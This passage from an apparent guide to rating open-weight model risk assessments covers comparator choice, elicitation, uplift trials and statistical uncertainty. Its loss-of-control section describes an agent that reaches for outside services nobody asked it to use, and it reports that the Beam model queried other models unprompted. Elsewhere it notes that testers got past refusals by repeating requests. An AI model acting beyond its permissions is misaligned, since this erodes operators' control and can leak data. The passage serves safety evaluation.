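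The marginal risk can be large even when the existing problem is small. The only one of the seven studies that Kapoor and colleagues considered complete, on child sexual abuse material, found in 2023 that less than 1% of such material on the forums it examined was photorealistic and computer-generated. But the researchers also identified harms that open models would add, including new images of children who had already been abused and more work for the investigators who have to find real victims. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse material.

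The evidence on cloned voices is weaker. The 2019 study that Kapoor and colleagues graded clearly described financial scams by people with or without machine-learning skills, but it made little direct comparison with closed models. A developer releasing a voice model can't use it to tell whether the marginal risk is low or high, and would have to make that comparison itself.

Openness also weakens watermarking, a defence against faked media of every kind. A company that runs a closed model can watermark each image or recording. Tse and colleagues note that people who run an open-weight model themselves can leave watermarks off or remove them, which makes fakes harder for platforms and fact-checkers to spot.

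An assessment can leave out some harms, but the developer should give a reason that readers can check. "The model cannot produce images" is a good reason. OpenAI's reason for not fine-tuning gpt-oss for AI self-improvement was weaker but still acceptable, because OpenAI published supporting scores. A rater should mark down an assessment that doesn't mention a relevant domain, because readers can't tell whether the developer dismissed the risk or never considered it.

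### The dispute over loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. Developers and researchers disagree about whether it belongs in an assessment of open weights. Tse and colleagues leave it out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does. They say they will add it if such evidence appears. Kapoor and colleagues also set aside AI takeover scenarios as speculative.

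Reflection assessed Beam for loss of control, biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and rated it "Limited" in all four. Reflection uses "Limited" to mean that Beam does not materially shift the balance between attack and defence, or materially expand the range of threats, relative to comparable open-weight models.

Tse and colleagues compare open release with proprietary release, while Reflection compares one open-weight model with others. A new model could be harder to control than any earlier open-weight model even if openness itself made no difference, and that would count towards the marginal risk of releasing it. The reason Tse and colleagues give can therefore justify leaving loss of control out of a general account of what openness changes, but not out of the assessment of a particular model. Their own framework does not really excuse a developer from assessing it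 either, because it adopts a companion framework's limits on loss of control, and the developer suspends release of a model that crosses one of them.

There are also reasons to think openness could matter. Tse and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safety training, and that developers can't push a correction to everyone who has downloaded the weights. Both would make a misbehaving model harder to deal with. Neither shows that openness has caused a loss of control, so Tse and colleagues are right about the state of the evidence. But developers can't observe how people use open-weight models, so evidence of a real problem could be slow to appear.

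Another objection is that nobody can describe loss of control precisely enough to test it. One company wrote in its safety policy that exact scenarios were "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that the company needed to model the risk anyway.

Some loss-of-control scenarios are easy to specify. Suppose a business gives a coding agent access to its files and the internet for a routine job, and the agent starts using outside services that nobody asked it to use. The actor is an ordinary company with no bad intentions, the defences are its access permissions and activity logs, and the harm might be a leak of customer data. Beam did something similar, though harmless. According to Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026), when Beam had web access, it began to look for other language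 models and query them, and to use online document-reading services. An evaluator could give an agent a hundred such jobs and count how often it goes beyond its instructions. A rater should look for at least this much detail before giving credit for a "Limited" rating on loss of control.

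## Checking the comparison with existing AI models

Once it is clear which ability matters in a threat model, a rater can check which existing models the developer measured and whether it tested them as thoroughly as its own model. For example, Reflection's "Limited" rating for Beam is relative to "comparable open-weight models", so it depends on which models Reflection considered comparable.

### Listing what people could already download

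The rater should list the strongest open-weight models that people could download on the release date before looking at which models the developer chose for comparison. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, publishes a table with each model's release date, how people can access it, and its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks. Epoch scores gpt-oss-120b at about 141. Two open models released in the ten weeks before it score slightly higher, Qwen3 Thinking at 146 and DeepSeek R1-0528 at 142. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with both, so its choice of comparison models passes this check.

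Models that share a brand name may not all be open-weight, so the brand name isn't enough to identify a comparator. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3 Thinking but offered the later Qwen3-Max only through an API. People also can't always download a model when it launches. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Moonshot has since published them, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. But a developer that released its own model on 20 July could not have argued that people already had Kimi K3's weights.

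The best open model overall may not be the best at the dangerous task. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested two open models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that each test a single hacking skill, V4-Pro matched Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 matched the newer Opus 4.6. On a long simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, while V4-Pro did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. V4-Pro would therefore be a fair comparator for a threat model about finding individual software flaws, but a poor one for taking over a whole network.

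### Which tests the comparators took

A developer can choose good models for comparison but compare its new model with them only on mathematics and coding. Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still don't measure models systematically against existing tools.

General benchmarks are a poor substitute for tests of dangerous abilities, partly because developers can train towards them. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers optimise harder for the public ones. Two models that tie on public benchmarks could therefore score very differently on a test neither developer has seen.

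Even when a document covers dangerous abilities, the comparison models may have been run on fewer of the tests. UK AISI and CAISI could run only some of their evaluations on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. They estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, whereas the other models' scores came from more tasks in more areas. They disclosed this and gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error. A rater can find such gaps by making a table of models and tests and marking which results the developer reports. An empty cell means the developer has no direct evidence for that comparison.

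### A margin of 10 or a margin of 3

Suppose a developer tests its new model and the strongest open rival on working out why laboratory procedures failed. The scores are invented and out of 100.

| Model | As released | After full elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 48 | 60 |
| Existing open model | 50 | 57 |

For example, a developer might put extra work into getting the best performance from its own model, test an existing model without that work, and report scores of 60 and 50, a margin of 10 points. If the margin is only 3 points when both models get the same effort, the other 7 come from the extra work, which an attacker could also do on the existing model. So 3 points is the better estimate of what the release adds on this test, although that may be too small to distinguish from chance.

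The same calculation works for any mixture of treatments:

reported margin = margin after full elicitation + gain the comparator missed − gain the new model missed

In the developer's report, the margin is 3 + 7 − 0 = 10. If the developer instead ran the new model as released and fully elicited the rival, the margin would be 3 + 0 − 12 = −9, and the new model would look much weaker than it is. If it ran both as released, the margin would be 3 + 7 − 12 = −2. The rival would wrongly appear stronger, even though both models were treated the same, because the new model's refusals would hide more of its ability.

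A rater rarely knows the size of these gains but can often tell which model the comparison favors. If the developer put more effort into its own model, as OpenAI mostly did with gpt-oss, a small margin is still credible, but a large one might just reflect the extra effort. If the existing model got more help, a small margin is suspect. Sometimes each model gets a different kind of help, such as extra training for the new model and better tools for the existing one. Then a rater can't tell which model the comparison favors unless the developer reports how much each kind of help improved the results.

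To judge whether the treatment was equal, a rater should look for four things:

- *Tools.* Every model should have the same web browser, command line and software for working through long tasks.
- *Prompting and attempts.* On its short hacking tasks, UK AISI gave each model five attempts, with the same limit on the amount of text it could process in each.
- *Further training.* If the developer trained its own model on specialist material, it should have trained the comparators on the same material or estimated what they would have gained.
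- *Refusals.* The developer should report how often each model still refused. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused UK AISI's tasks, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions), and the evaluators got past this by repeating the request a few times.

Even when every run has the same limit on text, an attacker can afford far more runs with some models than with others. At advertised prices, one full-length run on UK AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so $85 would pay for about 70 runs with V4-Pro. If the attacker's budget in the threat model is in dollars, the developer should also compare what each model achieves for that sum.

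Few developers can afford to retrain every rival model, but they can deal with refusals more cheaply by testing versions that others have already published with the refusals removed. Testing these wouldn't show what specialist training would add, so the developer should still state which way the remaining difference biases the result.

### The dispute over closed models

Developers often compare an open-weight model with closed ones, on the grounds that attackers can already misuse closed models. Attackers can trick these models and sometimes retrain them. Tse and colleagues note that some companies let customers fine-tune their hosted models, which can override the guardrails. They recommend comparing open releases with proprietary models as well as other existing tools, because a model that only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds little risk. They would evaluate a release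 most intensively if it exceeds the best closed models, and use lighter checks if it falls well below them.

The objection is that a closed model's provider can ban attackers. In the hospital example, suppose that a closed model could raise the original 200 gangs' success rate from 5% to 6%, but its provider bans four gangs in five before the model has helped them. Only 40 gangs benefit, and the expected harm is $20.8 million a year. If another developer then publishes an equally capable open-weight model, all 200 gangs benefit and the expected harm rises to $24 million. The release adds $3.2 million a year even though the two models would perform equally well in a test.

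These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how many attackers the provider stops. If it stops almost none, the closed model is nearly as available to them as the open one, and the comparison is fair. A developer that compares its model with a closed one should therefore give some evidence of how many attackers the provider stops.

Tse and colleagues accept much of the objection. They argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a proprietary one, since its developer can't control who uses or modifies it. This is hard to reconcile with applying lighter checks to every model well below the best closed models, because as closed models improve, a model can fall well short of them and still be dangerous.

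Kimi K3 may already be an example. UK AISI and CAISI found it significantly less capable at hacking than the leading closed models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the most capable US models completed 28.5. But GLM-5.2, the best open model at hacking until then, had averaged only 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so the two institutes concluded that it could autonomously attack small, weakly defended business networks if given initial access. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

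Kimi K3 was a clear advance over other open models, but a comparison with only closed models would suggest that it lagged far behind and added little. The comparison with open models better shows what publishing the weights would change, since people could already use GLM-5.2 without anyone's permission.

The evaluators had also switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, which the public versions keep on. This is the right way to measure what those models can do, but an attacker with an ordinary account would get less help from them. For attackers, the practical gap between Kimi K3 and the closed models was therefore probably smaller than the difference in their scores.

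Comparing a new open-weight model with closed models is still useful for some purposes. If the new model beats every closed model even with their safeguards off, its release almost certainly adds some risk. If there is good evidence that a closed model is below a dangerous level, and the new model scores lower under the same conditions, the new model is probably below that level too. OpenAI used o3 for this second kind of comparison, which supports a claim about absolute risk.

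A low score relative to closed models doesn't establish that the marginal risk is low. To show that, the developer would have to try the same tasks on the closed models through an ordinary account with the safeguards on, and report how often the models refused and whether the provider noticed. Even a result that suggested low marginal risk wouldn't cover attackers who need to work offline or train the model on their own data.

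### How far open models lag behind

Estimates of the gap between open and closed models help a rater judge how long a release's added risk might last. Epoch AI published one for general capability in May 2026, and UK AISI published one for hacking in July.

| Source | Ability | Open models covered | Average or range of lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
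| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 4 to 7 months |

For each day of its 2026 analysis, Epoch took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. This test is generous to open models, because one counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations Epoch makes by resampling its benchmark data. If Epoch required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag would be six months. Epoch says the true gap may also be larger because open models do worse on private benchmarks and closed companies don't always release their best models. The gap in scores was 8 ECI points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5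 and GPT-5.5.

UK AISI's estimate of a four-month lag comes from comparing GLM-5.2 with closed models on the short tasks. The seven-month estimate comes from the simulated networks, which UK AISI treats as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. UK AISI made no special effort to elicit the open models' full ability, so the real lag may be slightly shorter.

The two organisations used different tests and methods, so a difference of a month or two between their estimates means little. Neither covers biology, and UK AISI warns against applying its result to other capabilities. The lag also varies a good deal between tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a benchmark about assembling IKEA furniture.

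### How long the added risk lasts

A release adds risk only until people could have got an equally capable open model elsewhere. Suppose open models usually match closed ones after six months, and a developer publishes an open model that matches a closed one released only two months ago. Without this release, people would probably have waited another four months for an open model that good. In the first hospital example, a release adds $10 million of harm a year, so over four months it would add about $3.3 million. If the new model only matched a six-month-old closed model, it would be a typical release, and a rival might publish an equally capable open model within weeks.

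The calculation is rough because open models may not catch up after the average lag. In April 2026, UK AISI recorded some of its largest ever jumps in hacking ability, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it does not claim that open models will match them after the same lag. Rivals might also catch up sooner by learning from the published model. And if every developer excuses its release by pointing to the next one, the baseline keeps rising.

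A few months can matter a lot to defenders. UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. In the example, the release cuts that time from six months to two.

Because open models improve quickly, a comparison can be out of date before the developer publishes it. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model at hacking, with 24% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3, launched in mid-July, scored 32%. A developer that compared its model with GLM-5.2 in June and released it in August without updating the comparison would overstate its margin on that benchmark by 8 points.

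Changes to the developer's own model can also make the original comparison wrong, but in the other direction. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after any material change to the training data, later training, architecture, tools or release mode. For example, a developer that first offers a model through an API and later publishes its weights has changed the release mode, so the original comparison no longer covers what people can do with the model.

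The provider of a closed comparator may also withdraw the model or fix the weakness that let attackers misuse it, and then the claim that attackers can already get this help is no longer true. Open comparators don't have this problem. A rater should note when testing ended, when the developer published the weights, and when each comparator came out. Because the lag is only four to seven months, a delay of two or three months between testing and release needs an explanation.

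### The EU's rule for reference models

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) has a formal rule on when a company may rely on comparison with another general-purpose AI (GPAI) model. According to the European Commission, this part of the Code matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models, which are subject to the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. A company that has signed the Code can skip some of the Code's requirements, including independent external evaluation, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model*.

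The reference model must meet three conditions for the risk in question:

1. It has been through the Code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office, or it was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025.
2. The company has "sufficient visibility" into its architecture, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards and the conditions in which it operates.
3. There is no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable.

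The company must then show that the new model creates no materially different way for the harm to happen. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on every relevant light-weight benchmark, apart from negligible differences and small increases that don't materially raise the risk. The models must also have no known difference that could foreseeably make the new one materially riskier. If the company is unsure because it knows too little about the reference model or because its measurements are imprecise, it must allow a wide enough safety margin.

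The visibility condition rules out many of the comparisons in marginal-risk assessments. The Code presumes that a signatory knows enough about its own models. The same presumption covers another company's model only if the signatory has everything it would need for a full risk assessment, including the parameters. A signatory will almost never have all of this for a rival's closed model. With a rival's open-weight model, it at least has the parameters, but the developer may have published little about the training or safety work, so the signatory would have to argue that it knows enough.

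A signatory could solve the visibility problem by using its own closed model as the reference. The Code does not expressly forbid this for an open release, but it lists release strategy, and how easily people can remove a model's guardrails, among the possible sources of systemic risk. The signatory would therefore have to explain why publishing the weights does not materially increase the risk, which is the point in dispute.

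The rule is also stricter than an ordinary marginal-risk comparison because the reference model's own risks must be acceptable. A company can't justify a dangerous model on the grounds that a rival has already released one. The exemption for models from before July 2025 weakens this requirement somewhat, since they can qualify without the full assessment. Light-weight benchmarks may miss abilities that only appear after heavy elicitation, whereas for full evaluations the Code requires a company to match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in its risk scenario.

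If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or to complete the assessment it skipped. At the pace UK AISI measured, that is long enough for open models to catch up with the closed models that led at the start of that period.

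## Checking the comparison with people working without AI

A comparison with existing models doesn't measure how much AI overall has improved an attacker's chances. In the hospital example, the new release raises the gangs' success rate only from 5% to 6%, but the rate without any AI was 2%.

A comparison with people working without AI measures the whole rise in success that comes from AI, but not how much of it one release adds. If researchers gave some gangs the new model and the others only a search engine, they would find a success rate of 6% with the model and 2% without it, but the release accounts for only one of the four extra percentage points. To measure that one point, they would need a third group using the best existing model, and none of the main trials described here had one. If the new model turns out to be barely more useful than internet search, though, the comparison is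 enough to show that the release adds little, unless existing models make people worse at the task.

### Three baselines that answer different questions

Developers use several things as a human or non-AI baseline, and their documents often treat them as interchangeable.

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| A novice with internet search | How much does the model improve what an unskilled person can do? |
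| An expert's score on the same test | Does the model answer these questions as well as a specialist? |
| Existing non-AI tools | Does the model do this step better than the software or equipment attackers already have? |

The expert score causes the most confusion. Suppose a model gets 45% on a laboratory troubleshooting test and experts get 40% (both figures are invented). The model can't add much for novices if they would get 38% with a search engine, but it might add a great deal if they would get 5%. Readers can't tell from the expert score which is true, because it is the same in both cases. The human baselines in OpenAI's own biology tests of gpt-oss were all expert scores.

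The model's score doesn't show how well a novice would do with its help, either. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on SecureBio's virology test and novices with language models scored 28%, while the latest models working alone scored 55% to 61%. The novices scored lower than the latest models partly because they used older models, and partly because people don't get all the help a model can give.

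The trial in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* also distinguishes expert-level instruction from uplift. Non-experts wrote fictional attack plans with or without a model, and specialists graded the plans. By one measure, the model gave expert-level instruction in all four CBRN domains, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement over public tools only in the radiological domain.

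Non-AI tools matter most in cybersecurity, where attackers have plenty of them. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported that its open-weight Llama 3 models did no better than common non-AI tools at finding and exploiting software flaws. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues wrote in the companion security paper, *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), that no AI system had yet beaten traditional tools and manual work on real-world programs. But their scores were for language models on small practice programs, so readers can't use them to check the claim. The claim also applies to 2024, so a developer releasing a model now would have to run the comparison again.

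### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers give a model to some people, withhold it from similar people, and compare how well the two groups do a task. Many people use "uplift study" more loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends replacing the phrase with a description of the AI system, the human outcome, the population and the alternative. A rater can try to write that description from the developer's document. If the document omits any of the four, the result is hard to interpret.

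The largest public trial in a physical laboratory is the one that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. It followed these steps:

1. *Recruitment.* The researchers choose people who resemble the attacker in the threat model. Hong and colleagues accepted adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so "novice" here does not mean someone off the street.
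2. *Random assignment.* Chance decides who gets the model, so that the keener or cleverer people don't all end up in one group. An independent statistician put 77 people in the language-model group and 76 in the internet-only group.
3. *The internet-only group.* These people need whatever a real attacker would have without AI, such as search engines, videos and textbooks. Keeping AI out takes some effort, because search engines now show AI answers. The researchers blocked AI tools on the devices and the network. Four people still reported using AI occasionally, but excluding them changed no conclusion. The other group had the same internet access plus the models.
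4. *The task.* Participants do something safe that requires the same skills as the dangerous task. Here they had five laboratory tasks, using harmless materials, that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no protocols and had to work out which supplies they needed.
5. *The outcome.* The researchers define success in advance, so that they can't choose whichever measure gives the result they like. The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The researchers later lowered the bar for virus production, but they did so before they knew who had been in which group.
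6. *Blinded grading.* The graders don't know who had the model. Two coordinators collected the samples under code names and mixed the groups together before anyone assessed them. The participants themselves obviously knew whether they had a chatbot.

A trial's result also depends on how well participants use the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard based partly on interviews, notes that participants often use AI less than researchers expect and may not know, for example, that they can upload photographs of their experiments. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of the language-model group still never uploaded an image. For an open-weight release, participants should also have a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests.

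### The Llama 3 trials and what followed

Meta carried out two uplift studies for Llama 3 in 2024. For the study on hacking, it recruited 62 of its own employees. Half were experts in attacking computer systems, and half were novices with technical backgrounds. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge with the internet but no language model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with both the internet and Llama 3 405B. Wan and colleagues report that novices completed 22% more phases of the attack with the model and experts completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge.

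Everyone worked without the model first, which makes the result hard to interpret. What participants learned in the first hour could help them in the second, which would make the model look more helpful. But some were short of time in the second hour, or didn't like to interrupt the model's long answers, which would make it look less helpful. Nobody can tell which effect was bigger. Meta could have avoided the problem by having half the participants start with the model.

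The study on chemical and biological weapons had a separate control group. Teams of two, with either low or moderate skill, spent six hours writing a fictional attack plan. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had Llama 3 with web search, a library of scientific papers and software for running code. Specialists scored the plans for scientific accuracy, detail, the chance of avoiding detection and the chance of success. Meta found no significant uplift and concluded that the risk of the release making such attacks more dangerous was low.

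Giving the model good tools was sensible, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* leaves out much of what a rater would need. Meta mentions a "robust power analysis", a calculation of how many participants a trial needs, but doesn't give the number of teams or their scores. Meta also doesn't say whether it assigned teams at random or removed the model's refusals. The conclusion may well have been right for a 2024 model, but readers can't check it from the paper.

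Other developers have since used trials. Amazon paired automated tests with independent uplift studies for its closed models, as described in *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) and *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026). Anthropic's internal trials found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

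Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) give that account of Anthropic's trials in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* and report a larger study of their own. They gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, some with several leading language models and some with only the internet. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with the models as without them (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests with expert scores, novices with the models also did better than the experts, who had the internet but only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

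### What happened in the laboratory

Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial used models from about the same period, but the result was very different. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to distinguish no effect from a fairly large one.

The language-model group did better at some things. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also reached that goal about six days sooner, and they tended to get further through the other tasks even when they didn't finish.

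Because so few people completed the core sequence, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices could do such a task with only the internet, about 28% could do it with a language model, but the true figure could plausibly be anything from 15% to 52%. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result would have had if more people had succeeded.

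The models may have helped so much on a computer and so little at the bench because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up through practice and can't easily get from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits this explanation.

Another possible explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans checked this against the participants' chats and notebooks for the DNA-assembly task. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, which is a problem a computer can solve.

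Hands-on difficulty was a real obstacle, but a smaller one than the headline result suggests. In the original analysis, 56 people in the language-model group had asked for the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong pieces, and then used them. Only 29 people went into their last attempt with the right pieces and the right method. Of these, 12 (41%) succeeded and 17 failed. The other participants might not have done as well even with good advice, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better in the laboratory.

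### What a 2025 trial can say about a later model

A developer releasing a model today has reason to be cautious about citing Hong and colleagues as evidence that language models don't help novices in the laboratory. The researchers warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating worst-case risk from frontier models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle badly worded questions much better than the 2025 models did. These findings don't show how much a 2026 model would help novices, but they remove one reason to expect the old result to hold.

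The trial is more useful for judging a model of the same generation. Its participants could use o3, which mostly matched or beat fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology, so gpt-oss probably would not have helped those novices much more than the models they had. This is a reasonable argument for low uplift, though it is at least as uncertain as the trial's results.

The results for the internet-only group should also stay useful for longer, because they don't depend on any model. They give a rough idea of how often novices can do these tasks without AI. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of that group to complete the core sequence, almost three times the actual figure, but they had also expected the cell-growing task to be harder than it was. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that a lack of experience is weak protection because the simplest route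 to misusing biology needs only basic laboratory skills. The cell-growing result gives their argument some support, but the low completion rate for the whole sequence is a reason not to rely on it too heavily.

A trial with novices also can't show the most a model could help more skilled attackers. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who already know the subject can ask better questions and notice wrong answers, so they may benefit more from the same model.

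### Are trials worth the cost?

The obvious objection is that nobody can run a trial like this for every release. The laboratory work alone took eight weeks. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, for a total of more than 22,000 paid hours, and the results came out six months after the last session. Two of the companies released new models while the trial was still running. UK AISI estimates that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. If the gap in biology is similar, a trial of a closed model might finish just as open models caught up with it.

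*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) offers a way to decide when an expensive test is justified. EU law requires obligations to be proportionate, and the paper applies this principle to model evaluations. A test is justified only if it is informative enough about the risk to be worth doing, no less burdensome test would be equally informative, and its burden does not clearly outweigh its value.

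Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with cheap tests. If a model plainly fails a simplified version of a task, it is unlikely to succeed at the real one, and the evaluator can stop there. If it passes or the result is unclear, the evaluator moves on to a more realistic and expensive test. Their example is finding software flaws, and they don't discuss uplift trials, but the same reasoning applies. A virology quiz can be enough to rule out a weak model, but if a model beats experts at the quiz, the evaluator still needs to find out what a novice could do with it in a laboratory.

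The objection therefore holds for many releases but is much weaker for the most capable models. Mougan and colleagues would also consider the developer's size, how it plans to release the model, and whether it created its own constraints. A small company has a better excuse than a large one, but a launch date the developer chose is a poor excuse for either.

Developers can also share the cost of trials. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, part-funded Hong and colleagues' trial, which covered models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A trial every year or so, with one group using an open-weight model, would give many developers a reference point. Between trials, a developer could ask its new model the questions that past participants asked and count how often it still gave wrong advice. This would show whether a known obstacle remained, though it wouldn't measure uplift.

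Another option is a small pilot, which may reveal why a model helps or fails to help, but a handful of participants can't support a claim that the uplift is small. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical power, because a detailed description of how people use the model is more informative and regulators don't currently need a single go/no-go answer. But a developer about to publish weights does face a go/no-go decision, and it can't reverse a release.

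### What to accept when the developer ran no trial

A rater should check whether the developer's conclusion goes further than its evidence allows, and shouldn't fail an assessment just because it lacks a trial. In each case below, the developer should have tested the model with its refusals removed.

| Evidence in the document | Conclusion a rater should accept |
|---|---|
| The model fails simple tests of the step that stops most attackers | Little uplift at that step |
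| With equal elicitation, it does no better than a model from a published trial | Probably no more uplift than in that trial, for similar people and tasks |
| It only matches existing open-weight models, and nobody has run a trial of any of them | Low marginal risk; uplift over people without AI is unknown |
| It beats experts on written tests and has no comparable trial | Uplift could be large, and its size is unknown |

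"Unknown" is an acceptable answer for the uplift. A developer that admits it doesn't know, and explains why it is releasing the model anyway, should score higher than one that uses an expert's test score as if it showed what a novice could do. If the developer relies on someone else's trial, the rater should also check that the participants resemble the attacker in the threat model. For example, a trial with undergraduates is little help if the developer is worried about a trained microbiologist.

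## Checking how uncertainty is reported

A marginal-risk assessment has four kinds of uncertainty to report. Error bars cover only the kind that a longer test would reduce, so a developer that reports nothing else has left out the other three.

| Source of uncertainty | What could be wrong | Good reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | A model was lucky or unlucky with the questions, or with its answers that day | Number of questions and runs, and an interval for the difference between models |
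| Elicitation that fell short | The testers didn't draw out the model's full ability | Scores at several levels of effort, and whether they were still rising |
| Gap between proxy evaluations and real harm | Higher scores don't lead to more successful attacks, or lead to many more | The assumed steps from score to harm, with a range for each |
| Changes after release | Someone improves the model or gives it better tools | A date for the conclusion, and the changes that would overturn it |

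### Two models that both score 30%

Suppose a new model and an existing one each answer 16 of 52 laboratory questions correctly, or about 30%, and the developer reports that they are equally capable.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample of all the questions someone could have asked. Another sample would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures how large that variation typically is. For questions with right or wrong answers:

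standard error = √(score × (1 − score) ÷ number of questions)

The standard error of each model's score is √(0.31 × 0.69 ÷ 52), or about 6.4 points. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(6.4² + 6.4²), or about 9 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the estimated difference is zero, plus or minus about 18 points. The new model could therefore be much better than the old one even though they tied on this test.

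Even this interval is slightly too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that in simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails at a score of 0% or 100%, where it gives a standard error of zero. The paper recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older method that works for small samples. In OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss, for example, every model scored zero on the five cyber ranges without hints. If each range counts as one question, the usual formula gives 0% with no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 43%.

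### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "equal"

An ordinary significance test assumes the models are equal and checks whether the data contradict that. With two independent sets of 52 questions, the scores must differ by about 18 percentage points to count as significantly different. A developer can therefore make a reassuring "no significant difference" more likely just by using fewer questions.

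*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains that an equivalence test shifts the burden of proof. The developer chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice, and has to show that the true difference is smaller. In the usual version, at the 5% level, the models pass if the 90% interval for their difference lies entirely inside the margin. In the example, that interval is about plus or minus 15 points, so the models would fail with a margin of 5 points. Failing would mean only that the test was too short to tell whether the models differ.

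Marginal risk depends mainly on how much better the new model might be at a dangerous task. A rater can therefore look at the end of the interval that gives the new model the largest lead and ask whether a lead of that size would be acceptable.

The developer has to fix the equivalence margin before seeing the results, because otherwise it can choose one that the models pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) derived its margins from the data, so it reported them as the effect sizes it could rule out and did not claim equivalence. One margin was so wide that the paper called the result inconclusive.

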